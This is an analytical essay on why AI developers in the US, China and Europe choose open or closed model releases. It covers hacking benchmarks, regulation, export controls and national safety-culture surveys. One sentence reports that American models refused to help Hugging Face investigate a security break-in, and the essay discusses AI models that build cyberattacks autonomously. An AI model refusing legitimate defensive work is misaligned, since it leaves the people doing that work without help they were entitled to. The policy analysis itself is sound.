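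Under DeepSeek's relative tiers, GLM-5.3's classification would depend on the benchmark used. On ExploitBench, it beat every earlier open model and lost to the best closed ones, which would put it in L2. Its CyberGym result would put it in L3, and DeepSeek could not publish the weights without showing a safety margin. Two committees with the same attitude to risk could therefore reach different decisions by choosing different benchmarks.

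Outside tests also place GLM-5.3 below the best American models. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In Irregular's earlier *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 solved none of the tasks in the firm's hardest set. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That points to roughly January or February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

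Fasano and colleagues nevertheless treat GLM-5.3 as the kind of model Anthropic had worried about, because it can build complete attacks without help. A model can have this ability, which matters to attackers, and still be much less reliable than the first model that had it.

A fairer comparison is between two less famous models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI judged their hacking ability to be similar. AISI reached the same conclusion on its shorter tasks, but put GLM-5.2 closer to the older Opus 4.5 on simulated network attacks. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February as an ordinary hosted service, keeping the weights private but not limiting access to vetted users. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 with open weights in June. So when the models are about equally capable, the firms differ in whether they publish the weights but not in whether they vet users.

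Price also complicates this comparison. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6. The extra attempts help only if the weaker model sometimes succeeds, but two models with equal scores per attempt may not be equally useful to an attacker with little money.

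### Differences within each country

Chinese firms differ in how they release their models, which suggests that national culture does not decide release channels. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI publish the weights of their flagship models, while ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps the main models behind its Doubao assistant closed. Alibaba has done both within a year. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, recounts that Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service and then published the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max. Chinese culture did not change between those releases, and Beijing could have barred open weights but had not.

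American firms also vary, and several of the largest release some models with open weights. OpenAI and Google publish families of open-weights models but offer their most capable systems only as hosted services, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, released its first model with open weights on 15 July, one day before Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Amazon has published open-weights models and also sells access to Anthropic's closed ones through its cloud service. Anthropic keeps the weights of all its Claude models private.

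A narrower national difference remains. In summer 2026, several Chinese developers published the weights of their best models, while the leading American developers did not. Webster overstates the contrast by saying that American companies keep even their less advanced models closed, which is not true of OpenAI or Google. But the contrast holds for flagship models, except that ByteDance and, for a time, Alibaba also kept theirs closed.

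This pattern is hard to interpret because it is based on so few firms, and nearly everything else about them also differs by country. The Chinese firms that publish their models have fewer advanced chips and more trouble persuading foreign customers to trust their hosted services, and their models trail the best American ones. No Chinese firm is both at the frontier and well supplied with chips, so Anthropic's releases have no close Chinese comparison. Europe has only one well-known developer of this kind, Mistral, which is not enough to infer a European norm. Like Alibaba, Mistral has published some models and kept others for paying customers.

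### Commercial reasons to publish weights

A shortage of computing power is the best-documented commercial explanation for why Chinese firms publish their models' weights. American export controls have limited Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips since 2022, and Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its capacity. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets a firm like Moonshot use machines that other companies have already paid for, as cloud platforms such as Databricks start to host the model. He added that chip restrictions make openness more attractive but do not fully explain it. ByteDance and Alibaba face the same export controls but have kept flagship models closed, which supports his point. They are also far larger than Moonshot and better able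 to serve their own users.

Foreign customers may also prefer weights they can run themselves. According to an article reposted by longform.social, someone named Jain reasons that a company that downloads GLM-5.2 can keep its data on its own computers, while a company that uses Z.AI's hosted service has to worry that Chinese security rules could oblige Z.AI to cooperate with the government. Foreign companies that use American services could lose access, as recent restrictions on some Anthropic models reminded them. Even with open weights, customers can't inspect how the developer trained the model or be sure that it won't send their data elsewhere, as Stanford computer scientist James Landay points out. This evidence shows why customers might want open weights, but it does not show that Z.AI or Moonshot publishes them for that reason.

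Publicity is another motive. Webster argues that Chinese start-ups learned from the attention DeepSeek received in January 2025 that an open release can attract investors and staff. Z.AI's share price fits this account. It rose by more than 2,000% between the company's stock-market listing in January and late June, as GLM-5.2 drew attention, according to KrASIA. It then fell 3.6% on the day Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and the delay to its weights. However, we can't tell from these changes how much investors were responding to the models' openness and how much to their perceived quality.

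A developer that releases its model openly can also get noticed by the people most likely to recommend it. Axios reports that Hugging Face, which hosts models for other developers, used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models had refused to help. A security team analysing an attack may see a strict filter as a defect, so Z.AI can gain users because its rivals are cautious, without having to persuade anyone that open weights are safer.

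Cloud revenue alone can't explain why Alibaba switched, because it gives the company a reason both to publish a model and to keep it closed. Alibaba rents out computers, so it can use an open model to attract developers and then sell them other services. It can also keep the model closed to bring customers to its cloud, which is Webster's best guess about Qwen 3.6. A change in the terms of release may explain more. With Qwen 3.8 Max, Alibaba followed Moonshot in asking outside companies that host the model for a share of their revenue. If they pay, Alibaba can earn money from copies it does not run, so it loses less by publishing the model.

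Of these explanations, scarce computing power has the most direct evidence, at least for Moonshot. Revenue sharing fits Alibaba's return to open weights, although Alibaba may have had other reasons. Trailing the frontier probably reinforces the other explanations, because a firm with a second-best model has less to gain from charging for exclusive access and more from wide adoption.

### Belief in open development

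Some developers say they release models openly on principle. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in 2024 that open source was more of a cultural practice than a commercial one and that giving work away earned a company respect. Z.AI defended GLM-5.3 in similar terms, writing that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and also needs "an open shield." In other words, attackers can already study everyone's software, so defenders everywhere, including those no American firm has approved, should have strong tools.

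This is a safety argument, and it leads to a different release norm from Anthropic's. Anthropic wants a small group of trusted defenders to fix important software before attackers get similar tools. That works better for the companies on the list than for a hospital left off it or a volunteer who maintains a small project. Z.AI's approach reaches those people, but it gives attackers the same model at the same time. Two careful firms could agree about how well a model can hack and still release it differently because they disagree about who most needs help.

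Z.AI's behaviour gives the argument some support. The company publicly described GLM-5.3 as risky, admitted that it would lose control of the weights, and published them anyway. A firm that cared only about its image could have left out the warning or kept the most dangerous functions on its own servers. But Z.AI had promised the weights at launch, and withholding them would have disappointed its users.

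There are also reasons to doubt that belief is the main reason for these release decisions. Z.AI did not disclose the data it used to train GLM-5.3, although doing so would help outsiders understand the model. A firm with purely commercial motives would also release weights and withhold training data, because weights help a model spread, while the data might help a rival copy it. Liang's remark has a commercial side too, because a reputation for openness helps a company recruit researchers. Alibaba's decision to close one flagship and open another looks more like a business judgement than a change of principle.

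Statements from the closed side deserve the same suspicion. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote after Kimi K3's launch that a world dominated by open-weights models could become "a dystopian hellscape". Ball works for a company that sells access to closed models, and Liang runs one that became famous by giving models away. Both may be sincere, and people may also choose employers whose views they already share. But as long as a developer's stated principles match its business needs, readers can't tell from public statements which of them explains its releases. A clearer case would be a Chinese developer that had enough chips to serve its own users, had caught up with the best closed models, and still published its flagship's weights without charging the companies that host it.

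## How national law and regulatory tradition change what the same firm releases

Following one firm across countries tests the effect of law more clearly than comparing Anthropic with Moonshot. The largest such study is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organization. Its researchers listed 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They looked for releases that reached the European Union or the United Kingdom later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

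The four firms made most releases on time, delaying or withholding 11% in the EU and 7% in the UK.

### What held models back

GovAI counts 68 delays and non-releases. Its percentages work out to about 41 cases in the EU and 26 in the UK, so a release delayed in both places seems to count twice. The researchers attribute 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. That leaves three without a clear main cause.

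Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, usually caused the delays, rather than the newer AI Act. The GDPR matters because developers train models on text and pictures that contain personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video met more obstacles than text-only models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act delayed any releases, but the Act had little time to do so. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and regulators could not enforce them until August 2026, after the dataset ends.

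Meta had the highest rates of the four firms, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. In May 2024 it sent more than two billion notifications telling Europeans that it would train its AI on their public Facebook and Instagram posts unless they objected. According to CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, Meta paused the plan after Ireland's Data Protection Commission said it violated the GDPR. Meta then decided not to launch its next multimodal Llama model in Europe, blaming an "unpredictable" regulatory environment.

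The multimodal versions of Llama 3.2 had open weights, which are hard to keep out of one region. Meta restricted them through the licence, which gave no rights over them to people living in the EU or companies based there. This mainly kept legitimate businesses, such as banks, from using the models, since a criminal in Europe could ignore the licence and download a copy.

All four firms faced the same European law, so Meta's higher rate must come partly from Meta. One likely reason is that it wanted to train on its users' posts, which brought it into conflict with privacy regulators. It also released many open models with little commercial value in Europe, so it may have had less reason to spend months clearing them.

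The delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model available. The UK never waited for the top-ranked model on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while that model ranked first, though European programmers could use it through the API from the same day as Americans. Delays have also become rarer, and GovAI found none among the models the four firms released to the public in the first five months of 2026.

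### How far to trust the attribution

GovAI calls its attributions tentative. They depend on public sources, and a company may prefer to blame a regulator rather than admit that a product wasn't ready. Meta also had a political interest in the subject, since withholding a model makes its complaints about European regulation more persuasive. GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* describes an open letter in which Meta, Ericsson and Spotify complained of "inconsistent regulatory decision making" in Europe.

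The legal reason given for delaying a release can be doubtful. In 2024 OpenAI held back a new ChatGPT feature in the EU, reportedly because of the AI Act. Press reports pointed to the Act's ban on AI that infers people's emotions, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) noted that this ban covers only workplaces and schools, which made the connection with ChatGPT unclear. The ban also did not apply until February 2025, and OpenAI announced an EU launch in October 2024. OpenAI's lawyers may still have been worried, since a firm can respond to a law that it has misread or that has not yet taken effect.

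The 375 releases are not independent. A single dispute with a regulator can delay a whole family of Llama models, so the 56 regulatory cases may come from far fewer legal problems.

GovAI's method also misses some effects of law entirely. If a developer changes a model to satisfy European regulators and then ships the changed version everywhere, Americans and Europeans get it on the same day and the dataset shows no delay. When Anthropic offers Mythos only to vetted organizations, neither ordinary Americans nor ordinary Europeans can use it, so there is no public release to compare. The study is good evidence about when a model arrives in a market, but much weaker evidence about which release channel a developer picks.

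### Why the EU and the UK differ

The EU and the UK had different rates of delay even though the UK kept the GDPR in its national law, with small changes, after leaving the EU. GovAI attributes the difference to EU regulators enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to explain how it applied to language models.

British and EU regulators behaved differently toward the same Meta product, under almost the same legal text. Meta paused training AI on users' posts in both the UK and the EU in June 2024. In September it announced that it would resume in the UK after talks with the British privacy regulator, which did not formally approve the plan but said it would monitor it. Meta did not announce the same step in the EU until April 2025.

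The EU moves more slowly than Britain because an Irish decision about Meta affects 26 other member states, whose regulators can object, while a British regulator has no others to persuade. This difference in regulatory style is easy to mistake for British pragmatism or continental caution, but even a country inclined to take risks might be slow if it had 27 regulators.

### Comparisons of regulators before AI

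Scholars have argued for decades about whether Europe is more cautious than America. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), the political scientist David Vogel made the best-known case that the two switched places. Vogel argues that the US usually had the stricter rules on health, safety and the environment from about 1960 to 1990, and that Europe more often did after 1990. He attributes the change to public pressure for protection, the preferences of those in office, and the standards officials used to judge risk. In Europe, scandals such as mad cow disease had damaged trust in governments that called a risk small. In the US, Republicans and Democrats stopped agreeing about regulation.

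If Vogel is right, national character is a poor explanation, because Americans and Europeans would have had to swap characters within a few years. But Vogel relied on prominent cases, which can mislead. A researcher who remembers the fight over genetically modified food will conclude that Europe is more cautious, while one who remembers the American campaign against smoking may conclude the opposite.

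Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) tried to avoid this problem in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*. They compiled a list of almost 3,000 risks from the literature, drew 100 at random, and scored whether Europe or the United States regulated each one more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004. They found no significant difference in average strictness across the 100 risks. They did find some evidence of a modest shift towards greater European precaution after about 1990, which weakly supports Vogel, but the most common trend for most kinds of risk was no change.

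The case studies in *The Reality of Precaution* (2011), edited by Wiener, Hammitt and two colleagues, also suggest that knowing a government is strict about one risk tells you little about how it will treat another. Europe was stricter about genetically modified crops and hormones in beef, while the US was stricter about fine particles in the air and the chance that donated blood could spread mad cow disease. This is reason to be cautious about predicting a country's AI policy from its food policy.

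Sheila Jasanoff's *Designs on Nature* (2005) compares how the US, Britain and Germany decide whom to believe on biotechnology policy. In Jasanoff's account, Americans expect opposing experts to argue in public, often in court, and trust numbers that withstand the challenge. The British put more trust in individuals with a record of public service. Germans look for committees that represent all the relevant institutions and interests. An AI developer might therefore need a defensible test score in one country and the confidence of a respected institute in another, even if both governments accept the same amount of risk. Jasanoff's evidence is interpretive and comes from a few long controversies, so it can suggest why regulators ask for different proof but is less suited to measuring how much stricter one is than another.

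Differences between national regulators are easier to measure in drug approval, because two agencies often judge the same product. Kashoki and colleagues (2020) compared decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency on 107 new drug applications from 2014 to 2016. The agencies agreed on whether to approve a drug 91% to 98% of the time. When they disagreed, the most common reason was that they drew different conclusions about how well the drug worked. The next most common was that the company had given them different clinical data.

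Those rates sound higher than they are. Regulators approve most drugs that get as far as an application. Suppose each agency approved nine drugs in ten, choosing at random. They would still agree on

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82,$$

or 82% of cases. Companies also talk to both agencies before they apply, and the agencies work from harmonized technical standards. Still, two regulators with different legal traditions reached the same answer more often than chance would explain. AI regulators have no comparable standard for what a developer must prove, so there is less reason to expect them to agree.

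Drug regulation also shows how fast a regulatory style can change. In the early 1960s the FDA kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the American market while West Germans and Britons could buy it. Congress then required companies to prove that new drugs worked, and for years afterwards American doctors complained that drugs reached Britain first. By the 2000s the FDA was faster than its European counterpart. Downing and colleagues (2012) compared approvals from 2001 to 2010 and found a median review time of 322 days at the FDA and 366 in Europe. The change came from a 1992 law, not from Americans becoming more reckless. The law let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and the agency accepted deadlines in return.

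### What AI law requires in each place

Some AI laws restrict releases while others only require paperwork, and several of the strictest measures are still proposals. The table shows the legal position in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Effect on hosted models | Effect on open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Risk assessment and a report to the AI Office before release | The same for the most capable models |
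| California's SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | Public safety framework, and a report by the time of release | The same |
| US export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Withdrawn after roughly three weeks | Barred foreign nationals; Anthropic shut off everyone | None |
| China's generative AI rules | In force since August 2023 | Security assessment and filing for influential public services in China | No separate approval |
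| Tiered control of weights in China | Proposal by scholars | None | Security review for strong models, and a near-ban for the most sensitive |
| China's export catalogue | Draft, with registration required since 16 October 2026 | Foreign access through an API not covered | Registration now, automatic licences planned |

### The European Code

The EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to demonstrate that they follow the AI Act, which is mandatory. Signatories such as Mistral must use their own risk criteria to decide whether to go ahead with a model, and must send the AI Office a report before they put it on the European market. These commitments don't require them to wait for the AI Office's permission, so the decision is still theirs. But they must now explain it in writing to the AI Office, which can ask questions and, since August, impose fines.

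The AI Act exempts many open-source developers from some documentation duties, but not when a model is capable enough to count as a systemic risk, so a flagship model with open weights gets no general exemption. The *Code of Practice* requires signatories to protect their models from theft by hackers and disloyal staff, but it exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

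The exemption is sensible enough, since a thief who could download a better model for free gains little by stealing a worse one. It loosens as open models improve, so a strong model published by Moonshot or Z.AI can exempt a European company from a security commitment without any change to European rules. The exemption covers only protection against theft, so the developer of the weaker model must still assess its risks, decide whether to release it and report to the AI Office.

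The commitment also does not specify which comparison counts for the exemption when a model is worse than the best open model at hacking but better at biology. DeepSeek's own policy avoids this problem by ranking a model separately in each risk domain.

Under another commitment, developers agree to promote "a healthy risk culture". This makes it harder to separate the effects of law from those of organizational culture, since European regulators are now asking firms to have such a culture. If a firm starts rewarding staff for reporting problems after signing, the law may have changed its culture, or the change may exist only on paper.

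Evidence that firms obey even the simpler duties is mixed so far. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin looked for these summaries. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that many were very hard to find and the researchers came across some only by accident. If firms treat a disclosure duty this way, their private risk assessments may be uneven too, and outsiders won't be able to check them.

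### California's disclosure law

Several American states have tried to regulate frontier AI, but the federal government has opposed them out of concern about slowing development, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the most important state law for release decisions because the largest American developers are based there.

The law covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Developers must publish a report on any such model by the time they release it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Each violation can cost up to $1 million.

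SB 53 adds a penalty for lying, but it does not forbid the release of any model, however dangerous. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Under SB 53, a developer that publishes a framework and quietly ignores it breaks the law, which makes decoupling riskier than when frameworks were voluntary. The law also gives lawyers a reason to write frameworks that are easy to comply with.

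SB 53 has already changed what Anthropic puts in writing. The company's voluntary scaling policy has no threshold for hacking, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks that an AI carries out without meaningful human oversight, and the separate framework Anthropic published to comply with the law covers hacking. Reading only one of the two documents would give the wrong impression, either that the company leaves hacking to its managers' discretion or that it has a general rule on it.

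As training becomes more efficient, a developer can build an equally capable model with less computing power and fall below a legal limit based on it. A law based on tested ability would not have this gap, but regulators would have to agree on a test.

### Three weeks without Fable 5

The clearest case of law changing a release is Anthropic's Fable 5, which launched to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer after the US Department of Commerce ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using them (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). According to Fortune (2026), officials feared that users could get around the models' safety filters.

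The order required Anthropic to cut off only foreign nationals. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) explains that this included citizens of allied countries and even Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the US as an export to that person's home country. Online services usually collect users' email addresses but not their citizenship, so Anthropic could comply quickly only by shutting down access for everyone.

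On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but left Fable 5 restricted. For a few days, American law imposed something like the arrangement Anthropic had chosen for Mythos Preview in April. Commerce then withdrew the remaining controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying exports of the models no longer needed a licence. According to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to steps to limit misuse of Fable 5's hacking abilities. It began restoring access in early July.

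Anthropic's staff, culture and business model were the same on 11 June as on 13 June, and so was American national culture. Only the legal position had changed, and the release channel changed at once. This is much stronger evidence that law affects releases than a comparison between countries can give. But an emergency order that names two products is a rare kind of law, so while the case shows that a government can override a firm's release norm, it is little evidence of how ordinary rules affect that norm.

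Officials issued the order by letter, before any reported disaster and without a published rule. This fits poorly with the usual picture of American regulation, in which companies launch products and courts deal with any harm later. Nextgov reports that AI and security experts were unsure which characteristics made these two models uniquely risky. Without a stated threshold, other developers could not tell how dangerous a model would have to be to receive the same letter. That uncertainty could make firms more cautious, or it could lead them to consult the Commerce Department more.

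GovAI's researchers concluded from the episode that American national security concerns may now do more than European regulation to keep Europeans from the best models.

### Development and security in China

China regulates hosted AI services more tightly than the EU or the US does. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. The rules do not require separate approval to publish a model's weights, so a Chinese developer may face more checks before offering a chatbot to the public at home than before releasing the model's weights worldwide.

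Webster thinks Beijing has not made up its mind about open weights, though this can look like deliberate encouragement. The 2023 rules call for equal emphasis on "development and security", and Xi Jinping paired the two in a July 2026 speech. He called for openness and sharing, and then for AI to remain secure and controllable. Many foreign observers quoted the first call, but fewer quoted the second. Mandarin generally uses the same word for "security" and "safety", so the phrase can cover both foreign spies and a model that behaves unexpectedly.

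The principle of balancing development and security is broad enough to fit almost any policy. Beijing could justify allowing open weights as support for development, or banning them as protection of security. The principle may accurately describe how officials think, but it cannot be used to predict which release channel they will permit. Their past decisions are more informative. Officials allowed DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 to be released with open weights, and Webster infers from this that they found the risks acceptable.

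*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) gives several reasons for a government preoccupied with control to favor open weights. China has far less computing power than the US, and foreign developers who download Chinese models help to improve them. Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to a model whose weights they have. Banks, ministries and the army can also keep control of their own systems, because they can run such a model offline on secret data without depending on a supplier that might cut them off.

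An engineer at Z.AI also argued to Cheung and Wang that few people have enough computing power to use the best open models in a way that would threaten China. This argument is less convincing for hacking, because a criminal does not need to serve millions of users and a single attack with DeepSeek's V4-Pro is cheap to run.

Chinese officials could change their minds as models improve. Shen (2026) quotes Mark Witzke, who studies US–China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, as saying China "may make the same calculation as the US" about models as dangerous as Mythos. Webster thinks hacking is more likely than political dissent to change officials' minds, since the Chinese internet is so closely monitored that a dissident with a private chatbot would still struggle to reach an audience.

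### Proposals for tiers

Chinese legal scholars have suggested sorting models into tiers, with different rules for each. Chen Bing of Nankai University gave the most detailed version in Cheung and Wang's account, at a May 2026 meeting convened by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Under Chen's proposal, developers of basic open-source technology would only have to file information with a regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and would face export controls. Developers would in principle keep technology that bears on core national security closed, or open it only within strict limits.

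The scholar Huang Li proposes a list of models whose weights nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Taken literally, the condition about computer flaws would have covered GLM-5.3, which Z.AI advertised partly by citing flaws the model had found.

None of this is law, but Cheung and Wang note that a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV was explaining tiered control to the public by late July, and that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on the most advanced models. A developer that expects such a law has a reason to adopt its own tiers early. DeepSeek's December policy may be partly a response to this discussion, although DeepSeek ranks a model against its rivals and Chen would classify it by its importance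 to the nation. Because the policy appeared a few months after officials started discussing the same subject, it is weak evidence of what the firm would have done alone.

### China's October export rules

On 16 October 2026 China's ministries of commerce and science proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The catalogue was a draft for public comment, and it was still a proposal when China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) appeared on 2 November. The headline of Chan (2026), *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, wrongly suggests that the restrictions had begun.

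A registration requirement took effect immediately. According to answers from China's commerce ministry in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), companies must register before exporting any of the listed technologies until the final catalogue comes into force.

The draft treats release channels very differently. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (Xie and Huang, 2026) reports that the ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. A foreign customer who uses a restricted model through an API receives only its answers, so the draft does not cover that use. Installing the model on a customer's computers abroad would need a licence. Publishing open-source AI technology would also count as an export, but the government would grant the licence automatically, almost as soon as the company applied. Technology that is already public would not need a licence.

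The prohibited list is harder to interpret. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says it would cover core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure. These categories would not cover most commercial models. But the list also includes technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, while AI-assisted discovery of software flaws is only restricted. A general model such as GLM-5.3 can find flaws and write attacks that use them. Z.AI could expect an automatic licence if officials classed the model with flaw-finding tools, but could not publish it if they classed it with malicious code generators. In its explanation in Xie and Huang, the ministry does not say how it would treat a model that does both.

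So far registration has not stopped the best-known open developers. According to a state-media account cited in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026), DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, both registered and went ahead with open releases and overseas licensing within about a week. MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered some unreleased models, according to National Business Daily's *MINIMAX：已完成模型开源及海外授权使用所需商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). Officials are unlikely to have judged the final test results of unreleased models, so the procedure looks more like advance notice than a safety review. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, concludes that Beijing is still allowing open releases while making clear that it can stop them.

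The Chinese draft and the American order of June restrict nearly opposite things. The Commerce Department was concerned about foreigners using Anthropic's hosted service. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports that the Chinese ministry's rules cover transfers of the model itself but not access through an API. Cheung and Wang add that Washington has no legal tool for controlling weights. That is too broad, since the June order required a licence to export Anthropic's models in any form, but it does seem to hold once a developer has published the weights. The only American rule written specifically for model weights, from January 2025, exempted published ones, and the government rescinded it before it took effect.

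American firms mostly host their flagship models and Chinese firms mostly publish the weights of theirs, although export law gives each a reason to do the opposite. Neither export measure has had long to work, and an automatic licence is a small burden, but the norms are also older than the laws. In an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang, Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.AI, said that the company's flagship was closed in 2024 and that its leaders changed their minds after seeing how famous DeepSeek became by giving a model away. Li's other reason was that American customers would not accept a Chinese company's API.

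## What safety surveys across countries show about national culture

Researchers have compared attitudes to safety across countries by giving the same questionnaire to people who do the same dangerous job. Some of the best evidence comes from European air traffic control, where staff mostly work in their home country but follow many of the same standards. Staff tend to rate their workplace's safety practices lower in countries where people accept hierarchy or dislike uncertainty. The link is modest, and there is much less evidence that it leads to accidents.

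### How Hofstede scores countries

Two of Hofstede's dimensions matter most for safety. *Power distance* is how much people in a country expect and accept that some people have far more power than others. *Uncertainty avoidance* is how uneasy people feel in unfamiliar or ambiguous situations.

Hofstede based the original scores on staff surveys at the computer company IBM. Yamaç (2025), in *The impact of societal culture and organizational culture on nuclear safety culture*, puts their size at 116,000 employees in 40 countries between 1968 and 1972. Hofstede calculated a country's uncertainty avoidance index (UAI) from three questions:

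$$\text{UAI} = 300 - 30R - 40S - L$$

$R$ is the average answer on whether employees should always obey company rules, from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). $S$ is the average answer on how often employees feel nervous or tense at work, from 1 (always) to 5 (never). $L$ is the percentage of employees who plan to leave within five years. A country whose average answer about tension is half a point lower than another's has an index 20 points higher.

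The power distance index combines how often employees are afraid to disagree with managers, how they think their own manager makes decisions, and how they would like a manager to make them. Neither index includes a question about accidents, testing or physical danger.

| Country | Power distance | Uncertainty avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | 46 |
| China (estimated) | 80 | 30 |
| France | 68 | 86 |
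| United Kingdom | 35 | 35 |
| Japan | 54 | 92 |
| Denmark | 18 | 23 |
| Sweden | 31 | 29 |

Hofstede had no IBM data from mainland China and estimated its scores later. On these figures, Chinese people accept hierarchy more than Americans do but are less troubled by uncertainty. If accepting hierarchy and being troubled by uncertainty both weaken safety culture, as the European surveys suggest, then of the two countries with the leading AI developers, the United States has the advantage on the first trait and China on the second.

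### The air traffic surveys

*Safety sans frontières* (Reader, Noort and colleagues, 2015) analysed a survey of 5,176 operational staff, such as air traffic controllers, and 1,230 managers at air traffic providers in 17 European countries. Between 2011 and 2013, staff responded to 19 statements, including "People who raise safety issues are seen as troublemakers". The researchers grouped the statements under six headings, such as incident reporting and management's commitment to safety, and compared the results with Hofstede's published country scores. They did not ask staff about their own cultural values.

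Higher uncertainty avoidance and higher power distance were both associated with poorer safety culture in all six areas. The correlations ranged from −0.27 to −0.40 for uncertainty avoidance and from −0.16 to −0.28 for power distance, and both were strongest for incident reporting. Squaring these correlations shows that uncertainty avoidance accounted for 7% to 16% of the variation in safety culture scores, and power distance for 3% to 8%.

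The statistical tests overstate the certainty of these results because they treat 6,407 employees as separate observations. Everyone in a country has the same Hofstede score, so the study effectively compares 17 countries, which may also differ in wealth, labour relations and equipment. Hofstede's other three dimensions also correlated with safety culture in the predicted direction, but Northern Europe has the lowest scores on all five. With so few countries, it is hard to tell which dimension matters, or whether Northern Europe has some other advantage.

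The averages by region show how much opinions differed between managers and operational staff. Higher scores are more favourable.

| Region | Management commitment: operational staff | Management commitment: managers | Incident reporting: operational staff | Incident reporting: managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Europe | 4.24 | 4.44 | 4.08 | 4.17 |
| Western Europe | 3.47 | 3.90 | 3.23 | 3.42 |
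| Eastern Europe | 3.71 | 4.03 | 3.00 | 3.37 |
| Southern Europe | 2.50 | 4.03 | 2.26 | 3.55 |

In Southern Europe, managers rated their own commitment to safety about a point and a half higher than their staff did. The gap was only 0.32 in Eastern Europe, which has the highest power distance of the four regions, so hierarchy doesn't easily explain the Southern European result. That result also depends heavily on one provider, which employed 1,258 of the region's 1,916 operational respondents. A dispute over pay or working hours at that provider could have produced much of the gap.

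Comparing averages also assumes that people with the same opinion give the same answer wherever they live. Reader and colleagues found that the statements related to each other in much the same way in every region. But their model fitted the data much worse when they also required equal baseline answers, mainly because of differences among operational staff. Some of the gap between regions may therefore come from how people use the scale.

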